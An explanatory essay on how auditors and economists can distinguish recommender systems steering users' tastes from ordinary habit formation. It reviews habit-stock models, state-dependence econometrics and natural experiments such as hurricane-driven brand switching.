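# Telling engineered preference change from ordinary habit formation in users of recommender systems

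## What counts as habit and what counts as engineered change

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the videos on a home screen, the posts in a feed or the next song. People who use a recommender often end up wanting more of what it showed them. That alone isn't suspicious. People who drink coffee come to want coffee, and economists have long studied how past consumption raises later demand for goods such as cigarettes and alcohol. But a recommender can choose what to show next based on how the user responded to earlier items, which a café doesn't usually do when it serves coffee. So when a user's taste changes, it may have drifted through repeated consumption, or the recommender may have been steering it. An economist or auditor who wants to know which happened has to start by distinguishing the possible explanations.

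### The loop between user and recommender

A recommender and its user interact in a loop. The recommender shows some items, and the user consumes one or none of them. (Exposure means seeing an item, whether or not the user consumes it.) The recommender records the response and updates its profile of the user, which is its stored estimate of their tastes. It then uses the updated profile to pick the next items. The recommender's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show a user, based on the information it has about them.

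According to the trade publication PPC Land, the code that the social network X published in 2026 mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning model finds elsewhere on the platform. It ranks all of them by the predicted probability that the user will engage, based on their past likes, replies and shares. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a notice of November 2026, describes the same loop in TikTok's main feed, where the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends.

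A recommender's profile of a user can be wrong, and the feedback loop can keep it wrong. In the simulations in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022), the recommender updates the profile after each item in proportion to the gap between the user's rating and the predicted one, so an item that is never shown produces no update. A recommender that underrates someone's interest in a genre will therefore show little of it and have little chance to correct the error.

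### An invented case

On a hypothetical video service, users watched true crime on 10% of evenings at the start of the year and on 18% six months later. Seven explanations would fit this increase.

- Users differ in lasting ways. If people who never cared for true crime cancelled their subscriptions, the average among those who stayed would rise although nobody had changed.
- Habit: each evening of true crime made the next one more appealing.
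- Discovery: users learned that they like the genre. They would have liked it just as well a year earlier, had they tried it.
- Saved choices. Some users followed a true-crime channel in the first month, and its new episodes have turned up on their home screens ever since.
- The profile changed more than the user did. A few evenings of viewing taught the recommender to offer more true crime, and users took what was on offer, as they always had.
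- Fashion outside the service, such as a famous trial or a hit podcast.
- Steering: the recommender showed true crime because of what watching it would do to users' later tastes.

More than one of these can be at work in the same person, and they are easy to confuse. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that temporarily raised the ranking of clips in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who got the boost, and their engagement stayed higher for weeks after it ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing too little celebrity content to people who already wanted it, learned this from their responses, and kept supplying it. On that account, the lasting increase came from what the recommender learned about these users rather than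 from a new habit, and their tastes may not have changed at all.

Users' discovery of their own tastes can also be manipulated, allowing a provider to engineer demand without changing those tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes are fixed but who does not know them. After each experience she notes how much she enjoyed it, and she estimates her tastes from her whole history, much as in a regression. Her demand changes as the estimate changes. The provider chooses what she experiences and in what combinations. If two goods always arrive together, she cannot work out which of them she enjoyed. A provider who knew both her real tastes and her mistaken estimates could pick bundles that bring her no surprise on average, and so keep selling to her without correcting the mistake.

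### How tastes move with consumption

Economists usually represent habit by a habit stock, a running total of past consumption that fades over time and raises present demand:

H(t+1) = (1 − d)H(t) + c(t)

H(t) is the stock at the start of month t, c(t) is consumption during that month, and d is the share of the stock that fades each month. A second equation links the stock to demand. The simplest version is c(t) = a + bH(t), where a is how much the person would watch with no history and b is the strength of the habit.

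An example from the invented service shows how the two equations work together. Suppose three-quarters of the stock fades each month (d = 0.75), b is 0.25 and a is 2 evenings. A user who watches true crime on 3 evenings a month then has a steady stock of 4, because the 3 evenings added each month replace the 3 units that fade. If this user watches on 6 evenings during one rainy holiday month, the stock rises to 7. The next month's viewing is 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.75 evenings, then about 3.4, then about 3.2. Some of the extra viewing persists after the holiday, halving each month.

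*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) presents the best-known theory built on such a stock, which it calls consumption capital. In its basic form, the stock grows with consumption and depreciates at a constant rate, which is the formula above in continuous time. Becker and Murphy define a person as potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now increases later consumption. The definition is deliberately broad, and their examples include cocaine and cigarettes but also music, television and religion. The capital may harm or benefit its owner. They call addiction "rational" because they assume that people foresee these effects and take the later harms and benefits into account when they choose.

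Two features of the theory matter for an audit. First, preferences in it never change; only the stock does. An economist of this school could therefore deny that anyone's taste had changed in the invented service, but taste here means how much a person wants something now, given their history. Second, the system can be unstable. If the habit is strong enough compared with the rate of fading (in the example, if b is larger than d), extra viewing leads to still more viewing instead of dying away. A small push then ends in a large rise, so the size of a change in taste is a poor guide to the size of its cause.

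Becker and Murphy's formula for habit has held up better than their assumption that people act with its future effects in mind. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) applies nearly the same habit stock to social media and treats Becker and Murphy's model as the special case in which people have no self-control problems and take habit fully into account. In the study, some participants learned three weeks ahead that they would earn money for cutting their use. Someone who took habit fully into account would start cutting at once, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants made at most 12% of the early cut that the model predicts for such a person, even though they forecast the lasting effects of the payment quite accurately. People seem to know about their habits but choose as if they did not. Habit is also not harmful in itself. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction*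 (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), notes that it can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user.

Psychologists describe other ways for taste to move, and Curmei and colleagues turned three of them into equations. They write a user's taste as a list of numbers p, one for each feature of the content, and describe each item by a matching list v. In mere exposure, people come to like what they see often:

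p(t+1) = p(t) + γ(v(t) − p(t))

Each item a user sees moves the user's taste a fixed fraction γ of the way towards that item. Rearranged, this rule has the same form as the habit stock, with what the user saw in place of what the user consumed. In one advertising experiment, each additional showing of an unfamiliar product shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to its unfamiliarity.

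In operant conditioning, surprise changes a user's taste, which moves towards items that turn out better than their recent average and away from those that turn out worse. In hedonic adaptation, taste drifts back to a personal baseline whatever the recommender shows. In one study of music, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. In the invented service, mere exposure would increase true-crime viewing, conditioning could increase or decrease it, and adaptation would bring it back towards 10%.

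These equations are well-motivated guesses. Curmei and colleagues did not fit them to data from a working recommender, and they note that the simulated conditioning produces wide swings in taste that they could not find in the psychological literature. The equations also treat seeing an item and consuming it as the same event. This limits their use to an auditor, because a recommender directly controls what users see but affects what they consume only through their choices.

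### Three grades of engineered change

The word "engineered" is too broad. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems alter what people want, says this may happen "intentionally or as a byproduct of optimization". Neither phrase quite fits a third case, in which an optimiser exploits an effect that no person planned. The three grades are therefore by-product, exploited effect and intended effect.

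Preference change is a by-product when a recommender tries only to match users' tastes but shifts them in the process. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse this mathematically in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. Their recommender learns from the response to each recommendation and treats tastes as fixed, while its users drift towards whatever it shows them. The algorithm neither represents this drift nor aims at it. Even so, where tastes end up depends heavily on how often the algorithm tries something new, and algorithms that stick more closely to what has worked can polarise their users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) go further in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* and hold that any recommendation policy will influence preferences to some degree. If so, an auditor would want to know the size and direction of a by-product,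 not just that it exists.

With an exploited effect, the change in taste helps the policy score well. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the catalogue has more items that suit them, and an algorithm that learns from engagement over weeks or months may learn to recommend items that move users towards those tastes. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it, and the resulting drift can look just like a by-product. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a policy trained on long-run engagement drove users' preferences to one spot, and a policy optimised only for the immediate response drove them towards the same spot, though less strongly.

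Showing that an effect was intended requires evidence of what people wanted, such as design documents, targets or testimony. It is easy to read too much into an outcome. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M. Allcott and colleagues summarise the decision as liability for deliberately designing addictive platforms. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) gives a narrower account, in which the jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and her lawyers had concentrated on features such as autoplay. Both companies have appealed. Negligence is a failure of care, and autoplay prolongs viewing of any kind, so the verdict is weak evidence that anyone set out to cultivate a taste for particular content. An outcome can also be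 the opposite of what was intended, as when late-night use rose after the bedtime campaign that was meant to reduce it.

Steering means choosing what to show because of its effect on the user's future tastes. This includes exploited and intended effects but not by-products. The distinction is about causes and may not matter in law. The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok concern how the company assessed and limited the risks of its feed, and a company can fail at both without steering anyone. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the findings are not final and that TikTok can still review the Commission's evidence.

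### Two functions, and why habit strength cannot settle the grade

The problem has two halves, and it helps to write them as two functions:

T(t+1) = f(T(t), c(t))

E(t) = π(P(t))

In the upper line, a user's taste T next month depends on taste and consumption this month. The habit stock is a simple version of f, and a model of mere exposure would add exposure E as another input. In the lower line, the policy π turns the profile P into exposure. The two lines are linked only through behaviour. The user chooses c(t) from what is on offer, and the recommender updates P from what the user chose. Curmei and colleagues criticise an earlier model for letting the recommender's estimate of a taste act directly on the taste, when a profile can affect the user only through what the recommender shows.

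Habit strength is a property of f, while whether a change was a by-product, exploited or intended depends on π and how it came about. The invented service illustrates the difference. Suppose the habit is the same as before (b = 0.25, d = 0.75) and extra exposure adds 1.6 evenings of true crime a month from now on. Viewing rises from 3 to 4.6 evenings in the first month, then to 5.0, 5.2 and 5.3 over the next three months, and reaches 5.4 in the sixth, which is 18% of evenings. A little over 5 points of the 8-percentage-point rise come directly from the exposure, and the rest comes from habit.

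The 1.6 evenings could have come about in several ways. A popular series may have nudged many profiles towards true crime while the recommender worked as it always does. An algorithm trained on subscription renewals may have promoted the genre because people who take to it seldom cancel. Or managers with a cheap true-crime catalogue may have told their engineers to build an audience for it. The monthly viewing figures would be the same in each case, and a perfect estimate of habit would return 0.25 and 0.75. The same would be true if a podcast had supplied the push and the recommender had no part in it. The estimate does show how much habit magnifies a push, here one and a half times in the long run. That helps in judging how much somebody could gain by steering users, but it doesn't establish whether anybody steered them.

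Curmei and colleagues make the same point with simulations of a richer model. They held the strength of the mere-exposure effect at γ = 0.1 and changed only the recommendation policy. When the recommender chose items at random, users' tastes fluctuated around a neutral centre. When it always showed the item with the highest predicted rating, tastes converged on that item. Another policy showed only items in the direction the user's taste had recently been moving. It kept tastes circling, and it beat a standard policy on both engagement and variety because it kept changing what users wanted.

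All this assumes that the auditor already has the right habit estimate. It is doubtful that viewing records alone can provide one, because the recommender's policy also responds to past consumption. Suppose the invented recommender adds 0.10 evenings of true crime for every unit of a user's habit stock. Viewing then rises by 0.35 evenings per unit, of which 0.25 comes from the user's habit and 0.10 from the recommender's response to it. An auditor with only viewing records would attribute the whole 0.35 to habit.

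## Estimating habit from records of past choices

Fixed differences in taste between users can look like habit in viewing records, as can the effects of a recommender that responds to its users. Suppose the invented video service showed everyone the same home screen every evening, whatever they had watched before, and none of its users had any habit at all. One user in five is a fan who picks true crime on 42% of evenings, and the other four pick it on 2%. On average, users then pick true crime on 10% of evenings, as they did at the start of the year. Yet an auditor who compares consecutive evenings will find that users pick true crime on about 36% of the evenings that follow a true-crime evening, and on only about 7% of those that follow anything else.

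The gap comes entirely from the mix of people on each side of the comparison, since no one's choice on one evening affected their choice on the next. Fans account for 84% of true-crime evenings but only 13% of all other evenings, so the evening after a true-crime evening is usually a fan's.

### Structural and spurious state dependence

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gave economists the terms for this problem. In structural state dependence, doing something changes what a person does later. In spurious state dependence, past behaviour only reveals lasting differences between people, as on the invented service.

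Heckman explains the possibilities with urns. Each person draws one ball every period from an urn of red and black balls, then puts it back. Red means that the event happens (here, an evening of true crime). If all the urns are the same and never change, past draws predict nothing. If the urns differ from person to person but never change, people who drew red before are more likely to draw red again, and the dependence is spurious. If each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, the dependence is structural. In the remaining case, which is easy to overlook, somebody swaps a random handful of balls in the urn after every draw, whatever its colour. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, although no draw affected later ones. Econometricians call this an autocorrelated shock. An example would be a user's mood for dark stories that comes and goes over a few weeks.

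Heckman's definition of structural state dependence covers any case in which experience alters a person's preferences, prices or constraints. A recommender that offers more true crime after a user spends an evening watching it makes the user more likely to watch it again, just as a growing appetite for it would. The recommender's response therefore counts as structural state dependence even if the user's taste hasn't changed, so an auditor who has ruled out spurious dependence has not yet shown that anyone's taste changed.

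The auditor cannot separate these cases using totals for the whole service and needs each person's history. Heckman's basic test predicts a person's present choice from that person's earlier choices, with a separate baseline for each person. If the analyst uses one baseline for everyone, the differences between people go into the error term. Because those differences are correlated with past choices, the analyst then overestimates the effect of past choices on present ones. Heckman applied a fuller model to the employment of married women. Past work had a substantial effect on present work among women beyond their childbearing years and a weak effect among younger women. Methods that handled the differences between women badly greatly overstated the effect. Those differences also changed over time, so a fixed baseline for each woman would not have been enough.

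### The standard choice model

Most later work builds on one equation for how much a person values option j on occasion t:

U(j,t) = α(j) + λL(j,t) + βX(j,t) + ε(j,t)

The person picks whichever option has the highest U. The terms are:

- α(j), the person's lasting taste for the option.
- λL(j,t), the effect of the last choice. L is 1 if the person chose j last time and 0 otherwise, so λ is the strength of the habit.
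- βX(j,t), the effect of things that shift demand from one occasion to the next. In a supermarket X is mainly price. On a video service it could be the release of a new season or a programme's position on the screen.
- ε(j,t), everything else, which the analyst treats as random.

In the usual version of the model, a logit, a λ of 1 multiplies the odds of picking an option by about 2.7 right after the person has chosen it. Someone who would otherwise pick the option 10% of the time then picks it 23% of the time. An analyst who assumed the same α for everyone on the invented service would estimate a λ of about 2, although the true value is zero.

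The ways an estimate of λ can be wrong determine the order of the analysis. Analysts first let preferences vary between people as freely as the data allow, then check whether passing moods could explain the remaining persistence. Only then does it make sense to ask whether people have come to like what they chose, are avoiding the effort of searching, or have learned something about the product.

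Estimates of habit from ketchup purchases depend heavily on how the model treats differences between people. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand* (Keane, 2013) reviews Keane's 1997 estimates, which used the purchases of 1,150 consumers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 51 weeks. Instead of only the last choice, Keane used a fading sum of all past purchases, which is the habit stock on a different scale. When the model gave all consumers the same tastes, having bought a brand last time was worth as much as a price cut of 27 cents, or 22.5% of the average price. This fell to 9 cents when consumers could differ in their lasting liking for each brand, and to about 5 cents, or 4%, when the model allowed for seven kinds of difference, including tastes that drift. Differences between people therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the apparent effect of a purchase.

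But the 5 cents is the effect of a single purchase. In Keane's fullest model, only about 9% of the stock fades from one purchase to the next. His coefficients imply that a household that has bought the same brand for years behaves as if that brand were about 56 cents cheaper, nearly half the price. An audit that reports only the effect of the last choice could miss such a habit.

### Margarine and orange juice

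*State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) is the most thorough attempt to follow the whole sequence. It uses supermarket purchases from 1993 to 1995 by 429 households that bought tub margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice. Supermarkets are a good place to look for habit because they often cut prices briefly, which draws people away from their usual brand, and researchers can then see what those people buy once the price goes back up. Minute Maid made up 43% of the orange-juice purchases in the data, but households that had last bought it at a discount chose it again 74% of the time. This suggests habit, but the households that bought it at a discount may have liked it all along.

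To deal with that possibility, Dubé and colleagues had to describe how tastes vary across households without having many purchases from any one of them. A common shortcut is to assume that tastes follow a bell curve. On the invented service, users fall into two clumps that a single bell curve cannot represent, so the estimate of λ would rise to account for users who keep picking true crime or keep avoiding it. Dubé and colleagues added several bell curves together (a mixture of normals), which can reproduce clumps, long tails and lopsided shapes, and they let price sensitivity and habit vary between households as well. Liking for Shedd's margarine had two peaks, one among households that strongly preferred it and one among households that saw it as much like the alternatives. Five bell curves fitted the data clearly better than one, and ten fitted no better than five, but the effect of the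 last choice remained under this more flexible description of tastes.

Discounts help test whether passing moods, rather than habit, explain why households keep buying the same brand. A discount can start a habit, but it doesn't change a household's moods. If moods explained the persistence, a household that switched brands because of a discount would have no reason to stay with the new one. In the orange-juice data, the last brand bought influenced the next choice about as strongly after a discounted purchase as after one at full price. In the margarine data, its influence was slightly weaker after a discounted purchase.

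A related test is whether the price at the time of the last purchase helps to predict the current choice. It did for both products, which is consistent with the old price having helped to start a habit. Other possible explanations that Keane lists weaken this evidence: shoppers may judge today's price against the one they remember, wait for the next sale, or take a high price as a sign of quality.

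Something made households stay with their last brand, then, but it need not have been liking. Shoppers may repeat a choice because looking at the alternatives takes effort. Dubé and colleagues tested this with in-store displays, which make a product easier to find. A display for a rival brand should weaken the pull of the last one if people are avoiding a search. Displays did sell more orange juice, but they left that pull almost unchanged. (Margarine seldom had displays, so the test covers only juice.)

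Shoppers who are still learning which brand they like should depend less on their last purchase as they gain experience. Dubé and colleagues found no such decline as households bought a brand more often, and no clear difference between households whose main shopper was over 35 and those whose main shopper was younger. They concluded that the households were loyal, meaning that buying a brand had made it more attractive to them. The journal version, *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (2010), reaches the same conclusion.

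The effect varied widely between households. For the median household, having bought a brand last time was worth 28% of the average price in margarine and 21% in orange juice. For a quarter of margarine buyers it was worth at least 75%, and for a tenth no more than 4%. An auditor who worked only with the average would miss the users whom a small push affects most.

The case for loyalty rests on ruling out other explanations, and it is stronger for margarine than it would be for video because the margarine brands had been on sale for years and most households had probably finished learning about them before the records began. Dubé and colleagues point out that earlier research on television, where new programmes appear all the time, had traced apparent state dependence to learning. Even for groceries, the question is not settled. A dissertation by Bak, based on 28,724 households from 2006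 to 2015, found patterns that fit learning rather than switching costs, since only the first and second experiences of a brand affected present choice. A study of shoppers whose purchases were interrupted by a hurricane also contradicts loyalty estimates of this kind. Keane's review finds broad agreement that state dependence exists and that differences in taste account for much more of the persistence, but little agreement on what causes state dependence.

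### Records that start in the middle

Purchase records rarely go back to a person's first purchase. The model requires a household's previous purchase as an input, which is missing for the first purchase on file. This is called the initial conditions problem. The household's unseen earlier choices depended on the same tastes that the analyst is trying to estimate, so the problem is more than one lost data point.

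Analysts have usually taken one of two shortcuts. Some assume that the household had no loyalty to any brand when the records began. They then have to explain the first purchase by taste alone, which makes tastes look too strong and habit too weak. Others use the first purchase only to set the starting loyalty and treat it as unrelated to taste. But a household that starts with Shedd's probably likes Shedd's, so they mistakenly attribute later purchases that reflect this taste to habit, which makes habit look too strong.

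In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (2019), Simonov, Dubé and colleagues measured the error these shortcuts cause. The team, which includes all three researchers from the margarine and orange-juice study, first simulated 2,000 households with a known average habit strength, then re-estimated habit from real margarine purchases. The table gives the average λ under each shortcut and under their correction.

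| Records | No loyalty at the start | First choice treated as an accident | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers, 30 trips each (true value 1.0) | 0.76 | 3.04 | 1.07 |
| The 429 margarine households studied earlier | 0.67 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| 1,829 margarine households, 2006–2011 | 0.65 | 2.64 | 1.03 |
| The 713 of these with at least 10 purchases | 0.79 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

Simonov and colleagues put the bias at as much as a factor of 2 to 2.5. The estimate of habit can be too high or too low, but inflation is the more serious problem. Treating the first choice as an accident multiplies the estimate by more than two and a half in both full sets of margarine records, while assuming no loyalty lowers it by around 40%. They conclude that the earlier margarine study underestimated habit. Suppose a household would buy a brand 10% of the time if it had no loyalty to any. Using the averages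 for the 429 households, the chance that it buys the brand again right after a purchase is 18% with the shortcut that lowers the estimate, 71% with the one that raises it, and 26% after the correction.

The correction fills in the missing starting point by simulation. For any guess at a household's tastes and habit, the model predicts how often that household would be loyal to each brand in the long run. The method draws a starting loyalty at random from those long-run shares, uses it to improve the guess about tastes, and repeats the two steps many thousands of times. For example, a user of the invented service who picks true crime on 30% of evenings after a true-crime evening and on 10% after any other would watch it on 12.5% of evenings in the long run. The method would therefore start this user as a recent true-crime viewer in 12.5% of draws. For a keener user, with chances of 60% and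 40%, the share would be half.

All this assumes that behaviour had already settled into its long-run pattern when the records began. Simonov and colleagues consider that plausible for products like margarine, but it is much less plausible for a video service where true-crime viewing nearly doubled in six months. An auditor could ask for records starting from the day each user signed up, and so avoid guessing at earlier viewing on the service. Those records would still omit any true crime the user had watched elsewhere.

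Longer records help too. In simulations with 100 purchases per household, the two shortcuts gave estimates of 0.96 and 1.06, against a true value of 1.0. A household would need well over a decade to buy margarine 100 times, but someone who watches every evening makes 100 choices in little more than three months. However, how often people switch matters more than how many choices they make. Of the simulated shoppers with 30 trips, 45% never left the brand they started with, and it is very hard to tell habit from taste in someone who never switches.

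### Habit across thousands of products

A supermarket aisle has a handful of margarines, while a video catalogue may have thousands of titles, most of which any one user has never opened. Nobody can estimate a separate taste and a separate habit for every combination of user and title. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (Brunner, Heiss and Schmidt, 2026) instead describes each consumer with a short list of numbers that applies to every category of product. Each product has three matching lists, which turn the consumer's numbers into a liking for the product, a sensitivity to its price and a tendency to buy it again. This lets an analyst use a person's purchases in one category to estimate their tastes and habits in another. Many recommenders use the same method to predict what a user will like.

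Brunner and colleagues tested the method on simulated shoppers. With 40 shoppers making 20 trips each, its predictions became more accurate as the number of categories rose towards 200. A version without the last-choice effect hardly improved, because extra data could not make up for leaving out habit. With ten categories, increasing the trips per shopper from 5 to 20 cut the prediction error roughly in half.

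Leaving out habit also made the estimates of price sensitivity unreliable. With habit in the model, a rise in a product's price reduced its estimated sales in every case. Without it, the estimates were so uncertain that the 95% intervals included zero for every product. This happened because shoppers with a habit often keep buying a brand after its price rises, and a model without habit can only represent this as low sensitivity to price. On a video service, position on the screen influences choices in some of the ways that price does in a shop, so an auditor who ignored habit might underestimate how readily users respond to what the recommender shows them.

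These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Brunner and colleagues built habits into the simulated shoppers, made prices move at random, and set first choices in a way that avoids the initial conditions problem. The fast approximation that makes such large models practical tends to understate how uncertain the estimates are.

*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) studies 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 households, using a method that does not assume that households' tastes for each product follow a bell curve or any other pattern. It also lets habit differ by product. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) sorts cola buyers into as many as ten types, each with its own tastes, price sensitivity and habit. Buyers in this model also plan ahead, as in Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction, which requires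 tracking prices and last purchases across 546,875 possible states. Sorting people into types makes such a model manageable, but Keane warns that it tends to understate how much people differ, and differences that the types miss can end up in the habit estimate.

### When to distrust a habit estimate

An easy check is to shuffle each person's choices into a random order and estimate the model again. Shuffling removes any effect of one choice on the next but preserves lasting tastes. On the invented service with its fans and non-fans, the 36% and 7% would stay the same after shuffling, so the auditor would know that habit did not cause the gap. Dubé and colleagues ran this check using a score that rises with a model's fit to the data and falls with its complexity. For orange juice, adding the last-choice effect raised the score by 94 points with the purchases in their true order and by 25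 points with them shuffled. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the sequence, though perhaps not all of it. For margarine, shuffling removed the improvement completely.

The estimate of habit should also stop falling as the model allows for more differences between people. If it is still falling when the analyst runs out of data or computing time, it is best treated as an upper limit.

For the initial conditions problem, Simonov and colleagues suggest running both shortcuts and comparing the estimates. If both are close to zero, there is probably no habit. If they agree on a higher figure, the records are long enough. If they are far apart, as in the margarine data, the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about unrecorded choices. However, the true value can lie outside the two estimates, as it did in a simulation where shoppers tended to avoid whatever they had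 bought last.

A change of surroundings can reveal whether a habit estimate measures something other than liking. Thomadsen's preliminary draft, *The Impact of Switching Stores on State Dependence in Brand Choice* (2012), compared shoppers who returned to the same supermarket with shoppers who went to a different one. Across 18 kinds of product, the last brand bought had a weaker effect on the next choice in a different store. For the median shopper, staying in the same store added the equivalent of 33 cents to that effect, or 12% of the average price. When people went back to a store they had used before, the brand they had last bought there affected their choice more than the brand they had bought most recently somewhere else. If the habit were purely a stronger liking for the brand, it should have been equally strong in any store. Thomadsen suggests that people may search more carefully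 in a less familiar shop, or that familiar surroundings may prompt familiar choices. A user's home screen could influence choices in a similar way.

An estimate can pass the shuffling test and still mix up the user's habit with the recommender's response to it, because both depend on the order in which the user watched things. Grocery studies avoid this problem because, as Keane argues, one shopper is too small a part of the market for their tastes to affect prices. On a video service, adding screen position to the model as if it were a price would not help, because position depends on the user's tastes and past viewing. The auditor needs changes in exposure that have some other cause, or a model of how the recommender chooses, such as one researchers have built for Netflix.

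## Testing for habit by interrupting consumption

When ordinary viewing records mix a user's habit with the recommender's response to it, an auditor can look for a period when something outside the user's control temporarily changed what the user consumed. If users return to their old behaviour as soon as the interruption ends, it did not change what they want. Any part of the change that remains is carry-over, which suggests that past consumption affects present choice.

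### How an interruption measures habit

Suppose a licensing dispute removes every true-crime title from the invented video service for a month. A user with the habit described earlier (b = 0.25, d = 0.75) normally watches true crime on 3 evenings a month and has a habit stock of 4. During the dispute the user watches none, and the stock falls to 1. When the titles return, the user watches on 2.25 evenings in the first month, about 2.6 in the second and 2.8 in the third. A user with no habit would go back to 3 evenings in the first month.

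An auditor could calculate the habit parameters b and d from these viewing figures alone. The shortfall in the first month after the dispute is 0.75 evenings, a quarter of the 3 evenings missed, so b is 0.25. The shortfall then halves each month. In the habit-stock equations, each month's shortfall is (1 − d + b) times the previous month's, so d is 0.75. Because the calculation compares users with their own earlier behaviour, the auditor doesn't have to describe how tastes vary across users or guess what they watched before the records began. But viewing must have been steady before the dispute. If true-crime viewing on the service was already rising, the auditor also needs a comparison group of similar users who kept their titles throughout, perhaps in a country that the dispute didn't reach.

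The method assumes that the interruption affects later choices only by changing what people consumed while it lasted. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. It fails if the service advertises the returning titles heavily, or if the recommender's profile of the user has changed in the meantime. The comparison is also biased if the keenest fans cancel during the dispute, since the auditor then sees only the people who minded least. Users may also binge on what they missed, which would hide a habit in the first weeks after the titles return.

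Even carry-over that survives these checks may not be habit. A user who spent the month watching gardening programmes may have discovered a liking for them, and would then keep watching less true crime despite liking it as much as ever.

The best interruptions have causes unrelated to the individual user. In *The medium-term effects of unavailability* (2006), Goldfarb used denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Such an attack shuts out all of a site's visitors, whatever their tastes. But it can still violate the exclusion restriction, because visitors may stay away afterward if they conclude that the site is unreliable.

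### Bottled water after hurricanes

*Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (Levine and Seiler, 2022) uses hurricanes as the interruption. When a hurricane approaches, people stock up on bottled water, popular brands run out, and late shoppers take what is left. Shops refill their shelves within about two weeks. If buying a brand makes people more likely to buy it again, some late shoppers should then stay with the brand they had to take.

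Levine and Seiler used purchase records from American households around 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017. They had no record of which areas expected a storm, so they looked for counties where people had prepared for one. They included a county if its sales in the storm week were far above normal for at least two of three product groups: bottled water, canned soup, and batteries and flashlights. This gave 15,838 household-events, counting a household once for each storm it went through. The main test used only the 2,201 households that bought water during the two weeks around the storm and had bought it at least four times in the preceding months. For comparison, they chose similar buyers at least 100 miles from the storm.

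Levine and Seiler measured how often a household bought the same brand of water as on its previous trip. Among 1,430 households that bought water shortly before, during and shortly after a storm, this repeat rate was 66.1% on the last trip before the storm and 60.0% on the first trip during it. For the first trip afterwards, they compared the brand with the last one bought before the storm instead of the one bought during it, and the rate was 68.2%. People had gone back to their old brands immediately, and the small rise from 66.1% was within the margin of error.

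The comparison with unaffected households led to the same conclusion. In the storm week, the repeat rate was 7.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Over the four weeks after the shops refilled, it was 1 point higher, with a 95% interval from 1 point lower to 3.3 points higher.

Levine and Seiler then estimated the standard choice model on bottled water, using the correction for initial conditions that Simonov and colleagues had developed. The average λ was 1.23, slightly higher than for margarine. A habit this strong more than triples the odds of picking a brand right after buying it. When they simulated a shortage of the same size for shoppers with these habits, the repeat rate stayed 4.6 points below normal over the following four weeks, far outside the interval they had measured.

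The model predicts such a large drop partly because the test compares the purchases just before and after a storm purchase. If each purchase makes the same brand more likely next time, shoppers will repeat a brand more often on consecutive trips than on two trips with another purchase in between. The purchases before and after the storm should therefore match less often than consecutive purchases do, even without empty shelves. So the missing drop is stronger evidence against this kind of habit than the modest amount of forced switching would suggest.

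Levine and Seiler offer two explanations for why the methods disagree about the same product. The first concerns the discounts that usually provide the evidence for habit in choice models. A price cut may come with an advertising campaign or a better place on the shelf that lasts for weeks. Shoppers who stay with the brand after the price goes back up may be responding to the campaign, but their choices will appear as habit in the model. A hurricane is unlikely to change the marketing of whichever brand happened to be left. The second is that the choice model needs more assumptions than the hurricane test, including assumptions about how tastes vary, how habits began and what random influences look like.

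Both explanations are plausible, but Levine and Seiler did not test which one accounts for the gap. They did not measure advertising or shelf position, and their choice model used a separate sample of only 272 households. If advertising explains the gap, it also affects Dubé and colleagues' research on margarine and orange juice. Their main evidence against passing moods was that people stayed with brands they had first bought at a discount. Their other tests, such as shuffling the order of purchases, would not detect an advertising campaign that ran for several weeks.

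A weakness of the hurricane study is that nobody observed the empty shelves. People preparing for a storm might have chosen a different water on purpose and returned to their usual one when life was back to normal. Two patterns count against this explanation. Spending rose a week before people began switching brands, which fits a shortage caused by a rush to the shops, and the brands they switched to were neither cheaper nor more obscure than usual. It is harder to know whether people drank the unfamiliar water before they next went shopping, and buying it could build a liking only if they drank it. The result also held for households that bought less than the median amount, which would have had less left over.

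For bottled water, the last purchase alone probably has little effect on the next one. The study cannot rule out a habit that builds up over many purchases, because most of these households had to change brands only once. It also gives auditors good reason to distrust habit estimates that depend on discounts.

### Upgraded cars and missing beer

When some brands are out of stock, shoppers still choose among the rest, and that choice reflects their taste. In *Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch*, Sudhir and Yang (2014) studied car rentals, where people sometimes consume something they did not choose. Customers reserve a class of car, such as a subcompact, but if the company has run out when they arrive, it often gives them a better car at no extra charge. The reservation shows what the customer wanted, and the upgrade changes only what the customer drives. The researchers could therefore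 test whether driving a class of car makes people more likely to reserve it next time.

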